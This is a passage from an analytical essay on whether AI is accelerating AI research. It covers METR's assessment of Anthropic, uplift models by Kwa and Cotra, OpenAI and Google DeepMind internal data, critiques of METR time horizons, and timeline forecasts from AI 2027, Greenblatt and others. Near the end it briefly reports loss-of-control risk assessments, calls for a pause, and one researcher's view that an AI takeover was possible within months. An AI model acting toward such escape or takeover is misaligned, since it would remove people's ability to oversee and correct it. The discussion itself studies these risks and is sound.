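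Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic is developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but omits the restriction to well-specified tasks. Models could improve that fast on tasks with clear answers and more slowly at the kind of judgement METR tested with its evaluation-design task.

### The index behind the estimate

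The public part of METR's case rests on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online explainer, describes the method for combining benchmarks as item response theory, a technique from educational testing. In its standard form, the chance that a model succeeds on a benchmark question is

P(success) = σ(a × (θ − b))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Estimating all of these together puts every model on one scale, even if no model has taken every benchmark. The index needs no human completion times, so it avoids the disputes about baseliners, but its points have no natural unit.

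Anthropic's version of Epoch's index covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. It shares few scores with Epoch's public data, so the two indexes are not directly comparable and outsiders cannot recompute Anthropic's.

The test for acceleration fits one straight line to scores before October 2025 and another to scores afterwards, then divides the later slope by the earlier one. METR estimated a ratio of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A ratio of 1.9 would mean, for example, that scores rose by 10 points a year in the first period and 19 points a year in the second. Different choices in the analysis gave ratios from 1.1, which is almost no acceleration, to 2.9.

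The ratio fell from 1.9 for Anthropic's models alone to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, in which case some of the later rise is only a correction and 1.9 is too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the Anthropic-only figure the better guide to its own progress. The public evidence does not show which explanation is correct.

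Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. He thinks one could still argue from the public models alone that scores jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise rose at the old rate. The unreleased models make that argument much harder, but nobody outside Anthropic can test them.

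Lewis's doubt about equal units applies here too, because a ratio of slopes measures acceleration only if a point near the top of the scale represents as much progress as a point lower down.

### What the redactions hide

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the assessment, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

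Ajeya Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the missing material includes METR's reasons for believing that AI is now the main cause of the acceleration. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the full version. Mowshowitz says Anthropic also redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Readers therefore have to trust METR on the 80% figure and on its finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

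Those two judgements matter more for timelines than the 1.9 figure does. A speed-up from a one-time improvement in training would fade, while one caused by AI could grow as the AI improved. Publishing the redacted evidence might not settle the matter. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it.

In the public summary of an earlier report, Anthropic said in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more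 informative.

The difference matters because Anthropic has committed itself to a threshold. According to Cotra's summary, it is met when capabilities advance twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

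### Asking Anthropic's staff

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied partly on a survey of employees about their use of Claude Opus 4.6 to argue that the model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. In May, METR replied that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and cited its own research on how badly people estimate AI's effect on their work. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

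METR also objected to the argument itself. Anthropic had considered whether AI could fully automate research, but AI could speed up research a lot before that point. METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, because later evidence, including METR's own tests, indicated that the model could not automate research in key domains. It advised Anthropic to survey more people, offer finer response options and report other measures that might give earlier warning.

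Staff have since reported much larger gains. Cotra cites informal reports from Anthropic employees of a roughly 12-fold gain from internal models. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls even a fourfold gain very unlikely for the models of the time. Taken literally, a fourfold gain means that AI helps Anthropic as much as if its technical staff had no AI but could do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. A person who sees an agent write a day's code in 20 minutes may report the gain on that task rather than on all their work.

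### Why faster coding need not mean equally faster research

Suppose coding takes up a share f of a researcher's time and AI makes it s times as fast, while everything else takes as long as before. The speed-up on the whole job is

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If coding takes up half of a researcher's working time, making coding four times as fast speeds up the whole job 1.6 times, and making it eight times as fast speeds up the job 1.8 times. Instant coding would only double the researcher's speed, because the rest of the work would take as long as before. A tenfold speedup would require AI to accelerate at least 90% of the work.

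The best-known figure from Anthropic is in *When AI builds itself*, which reports that in the second quarter of 2026 the company's engineers contributed eight times as many lines of code per person per day as they had before AI coding tools took off. Anthropic adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

Thomas Kwa of METR has estimated how much the eightfold increase in code output raises the value of research. He assumed that researchers used to spend half of their time coding, and that the value of their research is the square root of code output multiplied by the square root of other output. If other output stays the same, the value rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

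In Kwa's model, when coding becomes eight times as fast, researchers do their old mix of work 1.8 times as fast, do their new mix 4.5 times as fast and produce 2.8 times as much value. The gain in value exceeds the twofold limit because Kwa assumes researchers can change what they do. Someone who can code an experiment in minutes might run five versions instead of spending a day deciding which one to run. The three figures are similar to the kinds of uplift that METR distinguishes.

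How far code can replace other work is uncertain, but Kwa found that this barely affects the gain in value, which is 2.7 if code is a poor substitute and 2.9 if it is a good one. In the first case, researchers spend the time they save on other things. Code output could then have risen eightfold only if AI made coding about 23 times as fast, and researchers would now spend about 17% of their time coding. In the second case, researchers spend most of their day coding, and a speed-up of about five would explain the eightfold rise. If code were useless without a matching amount of other work, its output could at most have doubled.

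An eightfold increase in useful code would show that the rest of research isn't a strict bottleneck, but the extra code may not all be useful. In METR's first trial, the ten developers who could be compared added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Adjusting for this with Kwa's central figure of 1.83 reduces the eightfold increase to 4.4 times and the gain in value to 2.1 times. Nate Rush suggested that, with more low-value code as well, the real increase might be only about 2.5 times, for a gain in value of 1.6 times by the same formula. Kwa also assumes that people divide their time sensibly, but developers in METR's trial used AI on tasks where it slowed them down.

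Kwa still thinks coding agents alone have probably more than doubled what Anthropic's researchers achieve, with 2.5 times as a reasonable central estimate. Others at METR disagree. The figure depends heavily on the quality of the extra code, so the evidence doesn't seem to support an estimate more precise than 1.5 to 3 times.

#### From researchers to research

Making researchers 2.8 times as productive speeds up AI progress by a smaller factor, because experiments also need computing power. Kwa cites a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt, in which the overall speed-up is the labour speed-up raised to the power 0.55 if computing power does not change. With this formula, a labour speed-up of 2.8 gives an overall speed-up of 1.8, and doubling the overall rate of progress would take a labour speed-up of 3.5.

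Cotra works backwards from METR's result and gets a much larger number. Models improve because developers train them with more compute and researchers find better algorithms. Suppose each used to supply half of the progress. If compute keeps growing at the old rate, the pace of algorithmic progress has to triple for the pace of overall progress to double. If labour and computing power matter equally for finding better algorithms, that takes nine times as much labour (3²). Her range is about four to nine times. She raises it to perhaps ten because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, but calls this very uncertain.

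The answer depends heavily on which of METR's figures is used. If the same calculation uses the 1.4 from all developers' models, algorithmic progress has to be 1.8 times as fast and labour 3.2 times as fast, which is close to Kwa's estimate for the spring.

If the tenfold figure is right instead, either AI's help grew enormously between spring and October or AI helps with much more than coding. Cotra notes that the figure roughly matches the 12-fold gain that staff report, but staff reports have been too unreliable to be strong evidence for it.

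### Success on OpenAI's own tasks

OpenAI has published more of its data. *Research acceleration*, a September 2026 post, reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at public prices. The number of experiments per researcher was also the highest since tracking began in January 2025, although OpenAI notes that its available compute had grown a lot too.

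Besides these measures of activity, the post describes how OpenAI measures success. An AI classifier judges whether coding agents did what researchers asked, excluding sessions where the outcome is uncertain. OpenAI groups the tasks by how long a human would probably need. Between January and July, success rates generally rose across several of these groups. However, a person had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

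METR's task horizons, by contrast, measure only what an agent achieves alone. Even a short correction from a person can save a failing attempt, so assisted and unassisted successes are not interchangeable.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November follow-up subtitled "The jagged frontier", covers how often agents succeed without help and finds large differences between kinds of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs a trained model. A horizon averages over these differences, so a team that mostly writes inference code should expect much less from an agent than the agent's horizon suggests.

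The September post also found that high-level planning made up only a tiny part of what agents wrote. People still chose the research priorities and decided which results to pursue. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' time, which is the pattern the bottleneck calculation describes.

### Google's report of no significant speed-up

Google DeepMind's October 2026 safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon*, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. It found that AI is automating some components of the work but that humans remain involved. Both findings are part of the report's assessment of the risk of losing control of AI.

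Google's result matches what the bottleneck calculation would give if coding were a modest part of the job or if supervision took up most of the time saved. The result also makes it risky to apply METR's estimate for Anthropic to the whole industry. But Google DeepMind assessed itself, while METR assessed Anthropic, so some of the difference may come from how the two were measured.

### Are METR's horizons 33 times too long?

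In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam uses the OpenAI and Google data to argue that extrapolations of METR's chart badly overstate what AI can do in real research. He converted models' scores on Epoch's index into 80% horizons on METR's scale and compared them with 80% horizons for work inside the two companies. For the same models, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

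Naam also estimates that the best model on 1 September had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. If the ratios of 33 and 41 use the same internal figures, the converted horizons for the companies' own models were only six to seven hours. The new ratios are about four times as large because they use a stronger model, so that increase doesn't measure the gap between benchmarks and real work.

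The 26.7 hours also looks too high for METR's scale. In November, the newest models had a horizon of about a working week on METR's new suite. If that is a 50% horizon, and the 80% horizon is four to ten times shorter, as it was for earlier models, then the 80% horizon is between 4 and 10 hours. The six to seven hours for the companies' own models fits this range, so the 33 and 41 are the figures worth testing.

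#### Whose minutes?

An internal task that takes 12 minutes may count as a longer task on METR's scale, because METR times people who are new to a task, while a researcher at OpenAI knows the company's code. In METR's own repository, contractors took at least an hour longer than maintainers on small issues. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own researchers, 12 minutes of their work might count as about an hour and a half on METR's scale, which would shrink the gap from 33-fold to four- or fivefold.

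OpenAI says only that it estimates how long a human would take, so this correction may not apply. If OpenAI's classifier overestimates human times, as GPT-5 tended to for METR's staff, the true internal horizon is shorter than 12 minutes.

#### Tasks that no agent could finish

Naam also responds to the objection that some of the tasks in the company data are impossible. A researcher may ask an agent to find a bug that isn't there, or leave out information the agent needs. METR removes tasks like these from its suite when it finds them.

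Even a small share of hopeless requests would shorten an 80% horizon drastically. If 15% of requests are hopeless, an agent has to succeed on 94% of the others to succeed on 80% overall. With the slope of 0.6 per doubling used earlier, the 80% horizon falls by four-fifths and the 50% horizon by only a third. Employers have to deal with hopeless requests in real work, but people fail at them too, so counting them against the agent makes it look further behind a human than it is.

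Comparing 50% horizons reduces this problem. A success rate of 46% on tasks of two to four hours suggests an internal 50% horizon of a little over two hours. The horizon on METR's new suite is a 40-hour week, nearly 20 times as long. This comparison does not adjust for whose working time OpenAI uses to measure task length.

Naam is therefore right that METR's horizons should not be read as the length of research task an agent can handle inside a company, but the data do not show that METR's chart is wrong about what it measures. If the gap stayed at 33-fold, agents' horizons on internal research tasks would be five doublings behind the chart, or about 18 months at METR's latest pace of 3.6 months per doubling. A fivefold gap would mean a delay of about eight months.

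#### Is the gap growing?

A growing gap would matter much more, because it would lengthen the delay every year. Naam reports that between June and October, OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. If that continued, research inside the companies could remain far from automated even after the benchmark horizon passed a month.

The record covers only four months at one company. At METR's latest pace, the horizon should have roughly doubled in that time, but a small change in what researchers ask for could hide one doubling. If the share of requests with no chance of success rose from 10% to 15%, the 80% horizon would halve. OpenAI's September post says researchers gave agents longer, higher-level tasks as the year went on. People tend to try harder tasks with a better tool, so success rates can stay flat while the agents improve.

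Some of the widening may also come from the steepness of the line being compared with OpenAI's data. METR estimated the 80% horizon of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, at roughly one hour. Reaching 26.7 hours by September would take 4.7 doublings, or one every 1.8 months, which is faster than METR has measured. The gap between a line that steep and OpenAI's data would widen even if agents were improving on research tasks at the pace METR has measured.

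OpenAI could separate better agents from harder requests by keeping a fixed sample of old requests and running each new model on them.

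## How forecasters turned the findings into short or long timelines

Forecasting from the horizon chart takes little mathematics, but choosing the inputs is hard. People who accepted METR's measurements still arrived at dates years apart.

### From one hour to a working month

The table starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour horizon in February 2025. It shows when AI would reach a one-month horizon and two longer ones, at METR's original pace and at the pace METR measured on TH2.

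| Required horizon | Doublings from one hour | At 7 months per doubling | At 3.6 months per doubling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One working month (167 hours) | 7.4 | mid-2029 | mid-2027 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 11.0 | mid-2031 | mid-2028 |
| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | 14.3 | mid-2033 | mid-2029 |

At the faster pace, AI would reach a ten-year horizon at the same time as it would reach a one-month horizon at the slower pace. Two people who assume different paces could therefore disagree 120-fold about the horizon AI needs to automate research and still give the same date.

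An error in the present horizon matters less than an error in the doubling time, which affects every doubling still to come. If all of METR's horizons are ten times too long, AI needs 3.3 more doublings, which adds 23 months at the slower pace and 12 at the faster. The required horizon enters the calculation in the same way as the present one, but forecasters are much less sure of it because nobody has yet seen AI take over a research job.

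Shifting every date by a fixed amount works only if horizons on real work grow as fast as horizons on benchmarks. Suppose both horizons were one hour in February 2025, but the benchmark horizon doubles every 3.6 months and the real-work horizon every seven. When the benchmark horizon reaches a month in mid-2027, the real-work horizon is only 14 hours, and it doesn't reach a month until mid-2029. A comparison in early 2025 would have shown no gap to correct for. A fixed correction also fails if METR's timing errors grow with task length, as Witkin suspects, or if the doublings speed up.

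### The calculation behind AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a detailed scenario of AI progress up to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best people at virtually all mental work. In the scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. The forecasters considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their medians were later because their forecasts had a long tail of later dates.

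*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) predicts when a "superhuman coder" will arrive. This is an AI system that can do any coding task that an AI company's best engineer can do, 30 times as fast. The company must also be able to run 30 copies of it per human research engineer with 5% of its computing budget.

The forecasters started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes and chose a doubling time of 4.5 months. This was a compromise between three METR estimates: seven months over the long run, 3.5 months for recent models and 2.5 months on SWE-bench Verified. The SWE-bench Verified estimate deserved little weight because it depended on annotators' guesses at how long the tasks would take humans.

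Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of 1.5 months. Lifland put the requirement at ten years on METR's scale, although six months might be enough on real work timed by the best engineers. The METR figure is higher because METR's tasks are tidier and its baseliners slower. Lifland's 80% interval ran from one month to 1,200 years, or nearly 14 doublings.

With a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, AI would reach Jurkovic's threshold at the end of 2028 and Lifland's in spring 2031. The medians from their horizon model were earlier, both 2027, because the model included AI speeding up AI research and because both forecasters gave a probability of 40% or more to ever-faster doublings. After they adjusted for factors outside their models, Jurkovic's overall median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2030. Professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch gave 2033.

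The slowdown trial came out three months later, too late to influence these forecasts. But a second model by Lifland and Jurkovic already added time for some of the difficulties that the trial's developers described. For the step from small codebases to ones of over 500,000 lines, Lifland and Jurkovic each allowed a median of three months, while FutureSearch allowed 11. For learning to work without ready-made tests or detailed instructions, Lifland allowed six months, Jurkovic three and FutureSearch 18. The trial shows that such difficulties were real in early 2025, but it can't establish how long they will last.

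### The case for ever-faster doublings

In the accelerating version of the horizon model, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Lifland and Jurkovic's main argument was that long tasks differ less from one another than short ones do. Going from one-month to two-month projects may require fewer new skills than going from one-day to two-day ones.

Starting from 4.5 months, the time needed for n doublings is

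4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months

Under this formula, AI reaches Jurkovic's threshold after 29 months and Lifland's after 37. Their required horizons differ by a factor of 80, which would put the two dates 28 months apart at a constant pace but puts them only about eight months apart here. The total never exceeds 45 months, however large n becomes, so the formula gives an infinite horizon at the end of 2028.

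A computational physicist who writes as titotal made this the centre of the best-known criticism of the model, *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. Titotal pointed out that the date on which the curve reaches infinity does not depend on the starting horizon. When one Reddit user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in 2026, though the median moved to 2035. With a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, the same change would add more than 13 years to the forecast.

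The curve could be a fair approximation over a few years, as titotal accepts, but METR's data give no reason to prefer it to other curves. When titotal fitted two accelerating curves to the same points, they matched the past almost equally well, yet one gave an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. The 10% figure also had no uncertainty attached, although it was among the most important numbers in the model.

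The forecasters accepted part of this. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* says that fixing problems that titotal and another critic raised, and making some smaller changes, moved Lifland's horizon-based median from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. But the forecasters said they should have given acceleration a probability above 45%. They argue that an AI more capable than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, because METR measures horizons against human success. An exponential curve never reaches infinity in finite time, so growth has to become faster than exponential at some point.

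That argument is sound, but "at some point" could be long after AI has automated research. The claim about shared skills matters more for forecasts of the next few years, but it has an obvious weakness. A commenter on a post by the writer Benjamin Todd observed that a junior developer who can finish features that take several weeks can't necessarily plan a million-line project that takes years.

Progress may have begun to accelerate on some kinds of work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* argues that an agent that keeps noticing and fixing its own mistakes can continue almost indefinitely when its work is easy to check. Progress on such tasks is weak evidence about projects where the agent can't tell that it has gone wrong.

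METR's newer measurements do not settle whether the doubling time is shrinking. The accelerating curve implies 5.6 doublings in the 20 months from the model's starting date to November 2026, an average of one every 3.6 months, which matches the pace on TH2. But the curve also implies that the doubling time should have fallen to 2.5 months by now, and METR has reported no such change. If the accelerating curve is right, horizons in July 2027 should be about 13 times as long as in November 2026, compared with about five times as long at a steady doubling time of 3.6 months.

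### From the horizon chart to estimates of uplift

The LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons*, written after the release of TH1.1, said that time horizons had recently been growing tenfold a year, compared with just over threefold under a seven-month doubling time. The post gave a median of three years until AGI, but predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies could no longer expand reinforcement learning so quickly. It predicted that horizons would still be about ten times as long as they would have been without the faster period. TH2 showed no sign of a slowdown by November.

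The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has revised its forecasts in both directions. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025), released that December, put full coding automation three to five years later than its earlier model. A major reason was that the new model assumed a smaller boost to research from AI before coding was fully automated. Three months later, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lists the switch to TH1.1 and the horizons of newly tested models among the reasons for the change.

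By August the group was looking for alternatives to the chart. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that nobody knew which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. They added that people disagreed strongly about acceleration, which could produce very different dates. They preferred to use coding uplift among engineers at AI companies. They estimate how quickly uplift minus one is doubling, then extend that trend to the level of an automated coder. For example, an uplift of 1.5 grows to 2 after one doubling and to 3 after another.

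METR's trial is more relevant to this method than to the horizon forecasts. The trial's developers were slower with AI, so uplift minus one was negative, and doubling could never have made it positive. A forecaster relying on their own impressions in early 2025 would have found a trend to extrapolate, but the measured data showed none.

Todd used METR's trial to correct self-reported productivity gains. In spring 2026 Anthropic staff said that Claude Mythos Preview had made them about four times as productive. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd cited METR's finding that engineers greatly overestimate AI's help, along with an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research that the true figure was about 1.6 times. Todd calculated that a gain of that size would speed up AI progress as a whole by only about 1.2 times, too little to explain the apparent jump in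 capabilities. Uplift minus one is 3 by the staff's figure and 0.6 by Greenblatt's, a difference of 2.3 doublings, so a forecast built on staff reports could be early by the time those doublings take.

Todd still thought that if existing trends continued, something like AGI would probably arrive within three or four years. People with short timelines could accept the trial's finding that developers misjudged how AI affected their speed without expecting the slowdown to last.

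### The November move to 2027

On 10 November 2026, after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, the AI Futures Project sharply shortened its timelines. Its new milestone was a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would choose AI researchers alone over the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had put even odds on this happening before 2029. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected it in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

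The biggest reason was METR's assessment. Lifland and colleagues took its central estimates to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. That is about 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 = 1.74), while 80% of the added speed would give 1.8. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, an effect this large by November had less than a 4% chance. The 1.7 figure put AI's contribution five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

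They then estimated the arrival date in several ways.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
| --- | --- |
| Keep only runs of their model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Extend recent growth in "research taste", the skill of choosing what to investigate | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far AI has automated its research tasks | late 2027 |
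| Extend the uplift that staff report | mid-2028 |

None of these forecasts directly extrapolates the horizon chart. Their agreement is also weaker support than it looks, because several depend on data from Anthropic or on METR's reading of that data. The earliest date is especially fragile because it comes from keeping only runs that had a very low probability under the model. If the model has the wrong structure, those runs may match METR's figure for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues call their search for what went wrong in the model highly preliminary.

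If the overall speed-up is 1.3, the low end of METR's range, the same calculation gives an AI contribution of about 1.2, which Lifland and colleagues tried as an estimate for May. In that case, AI's contribution may hardly have grown since spring, and most of the reason for moving to 2027 disappears. They do warn that staff reports of uplift may be too optimistic, and METR's trial challenges those reports more directly than the rest of their evidence.

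In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the direction of the change but not its size. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worried that some people were treating full superintelligence that year as the expected outcome. He also thought that anyone who had believed Anthropic's and OpenAI's accounts of their own progress should have shortened their timelines months earlier.

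Lifland and colleagues also used their forecast to call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, arguing that companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher safe. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano also called for a pause that month, and according to Mowshowitz he thought an AI takeover was possible within six to 12 months. Lifland and colleagues base their urgency mainly on METR's work inside Anthropic, much of which outsiders can't check, rather than on the public chart.

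### Capability, usefulness and adoption

In many disputes, people with short and long timelines are talking about different quantities. The horizon chart measures capability, or what an agent can do alone on a test. The slowdown trial measured how useful AI was to particular people, and Fortune and other commentators contrasted its result with the industry's promises. Neither study measured adoption, the spread of AI through the economy.

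The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform society gradually, as earlier general-purpose technologies did, and adoption is central to their view. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) wrote that people who had warmed to this view because GPT-5 disappointed them might not have understood it. Their argument doesn't depend on any one model being weak, so a fast-rising task horizon does not refute it, and a slowdown among 16 developers adds little support.

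Slow adoption in places like hospitals and law firms need not delay automated AI research much, because an AI company can use a new model internally before anyone else has access. The sceptics' argument about usefulness is more relevant to AI research. Even a company that adopts AI immediately will gain little if checking, planning and waiting for experiments take up most of a researcher's day. Google DeepMind's report of no significant acceleration is better evidence for this argument than the trial is.

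### Greenblatt's longer road after the chart

Ryan Greenblatt held a middle position, using the horizon trend but not treating a one-month horizon as the endpoint. Early in 2025 he had thought very fast progress was plausible, perhaps bringing an eight-hour 50% horizon by August, but GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he cut his probability of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%.

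Greenblatt expected horizons to double every 170 days. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, so reaching a working month would take 8.6 more doublings, or four years. He gave only a 25% chance of AI reaching a one-month horizon at 80% reliability by the start of 2028. After AI reached that horizon, he expected it to take about two more years to automate research engineering, and then roughly three to 18 months to automate the rest of AI research.

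The post does not mention the slowdown trial, which had come out the month before. The two-year wait serves a similar purpose, though, by allowing for the difference between benchmark tasks and an engineer's job. Greenblatt's main disagreements with Kokotajlo were about that wait and about acceleration. Greenblatt saw a 10% to 15% chance that accelerating doublings would make horizons grow twice as fast as he expected, while Kokotajlo put it at 35%.

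Greenblatt's doubling time has turned out too long. At TH2's pace of about 110 days per doubling, the same 8.6 doublings would end around March 2028, close to the date he had considered unlikely. He also expected a two-week 50% horizon around the start of 2028, but at the current pace the week-long horizon of November 2026 would double to two weeks by about March 2027. It is still unknown whether the remaining steps will take as long as he thought.

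### Do month-long projects need month-long horizons?

Ajeya Cotra has made two forecasts of the time horizon AI will reach by the end of 2026. On 14 January, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, her median was 24 hours, with a middle 60% range of 15 to 40 hours. METR then estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. By 5 March she considered her forecast much too conservative, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* she guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year.

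TH2's figure of about a working week (40 hours) matches the top of Cotra's January range. It is well short of her March guess, since going from 40 hours to 100 takes 1.3 doublings, or nearly five months at the current pace. Cotra may have overcorrected in March, although METR's measurements are imprecise for tasks this long.

Cotra's more lasting contribution is an argument about what such horizons mean. She suggests that few tasks are intrinsically a year long, because longer projects can usually be divided into smaller ones. Debugging one failing test takes an hour, and splitting the work among several people would only make it harder, because each step depends on what the last one revealed. A simple browser game that takes a day to write divides a little better, but its parts keep affecting one another. A month-long project often benefits from a written design and separate pieces of work,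 and companies almost always divide projects that take years. A mathematician's long struggle with a hard conjecture might be an exception.

If large projects were just collections of shorter tasks, agents with an 80-hour horizon could work on projects of any size. Some would divide up the work and keep records, while others carried out the pieces. The required horizon would fall from Lifland's ten years to two working weeks, removing eight doublings, or about two and a half years at the current pace.

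Cotra doubts that this will fully work. People on a large project benefit from an understanding of the whole that written instructions don't capture, and dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months. But agents are cheap and patient enough to keep far more records than human teams do. One of her colleagues at METR proposed measuring a task by how long a large team would need to finish it, which would distinguish tasks that are merely large from those whose steps must happen in sequence.

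In AI research, the argument applies best to building and running experiments that someone has already planned. Deciding which experiment to run next depends on the last result and on an understanding of the whole project, so it looks more like Cotra's hour of debugging than a project that a manager can divide up and assign.

### How the forecasts have fared

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

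Most forecasters on a panel that Todd joined in August 2025 expected METR's 80% horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Todd had predicted six hours, which looked on track in October. He did much worse on the maths benchmark FrontierMath, where he predicted that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026 and it reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a major open maths problem was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had forecast such progress in July 2025, and Marcus had dismissed his forecast as "pure fantasy".

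Todd blames his early misses partly on uncertainty about the pace. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last, so he often chose numbers halfway between the faster and slower trends. On the horizon chart, one hour in February 2025 becomes nine hours by the end of 2026 if the horizon doubles every seven months, and 69 hours if it doubles every 3.6 months.

Todd's claim that almost everyone underestimated AI is too broad for 2025 alone. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median forecasts were nearly exact on RE-Bench and FrontierMath and fairly close on SWE-bench Verified. The clear miss was a cybersecurity benchmark, where AI scored 82% and the median forecast was 62%. Much of the underestimation he describes was in forecasts about 2026.

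Todd found that AI had no large effect on GDP or employment by October 2026. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that adoption will be slow, but most forecasters, including Todd, had also expected little effect this soon, so the finding does not favour slow adoption over a later jump.

*AI 2027* has held up better than its critics might have expected, though progress has been slower than it predicted. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace in early 2026, which they later revised to about 75%. Todd estimated 70% to 90%. Revenue, however, grew faster than predicted. The scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, and Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

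Averages like this can hide uplift, the number that matters most for automated research. The newsletter Second Thoughts pointed out that, by the forecasters' own grading, uplift was only 17% of the predicted level, and that the 65% came mostly from benchmark scores and data-centre construction. One of the *AI 2027* forecasters replied that revenue had since overtaken the prediction. But companies can earn more from AI without doing their own research any faster.

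In November, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the story. A closely related quantity was far behind the story in an estimate about nine months earlier, so either AI's help with research grew extraordinarily fast during 2026 or at least one of the two estimates is badly wrong.
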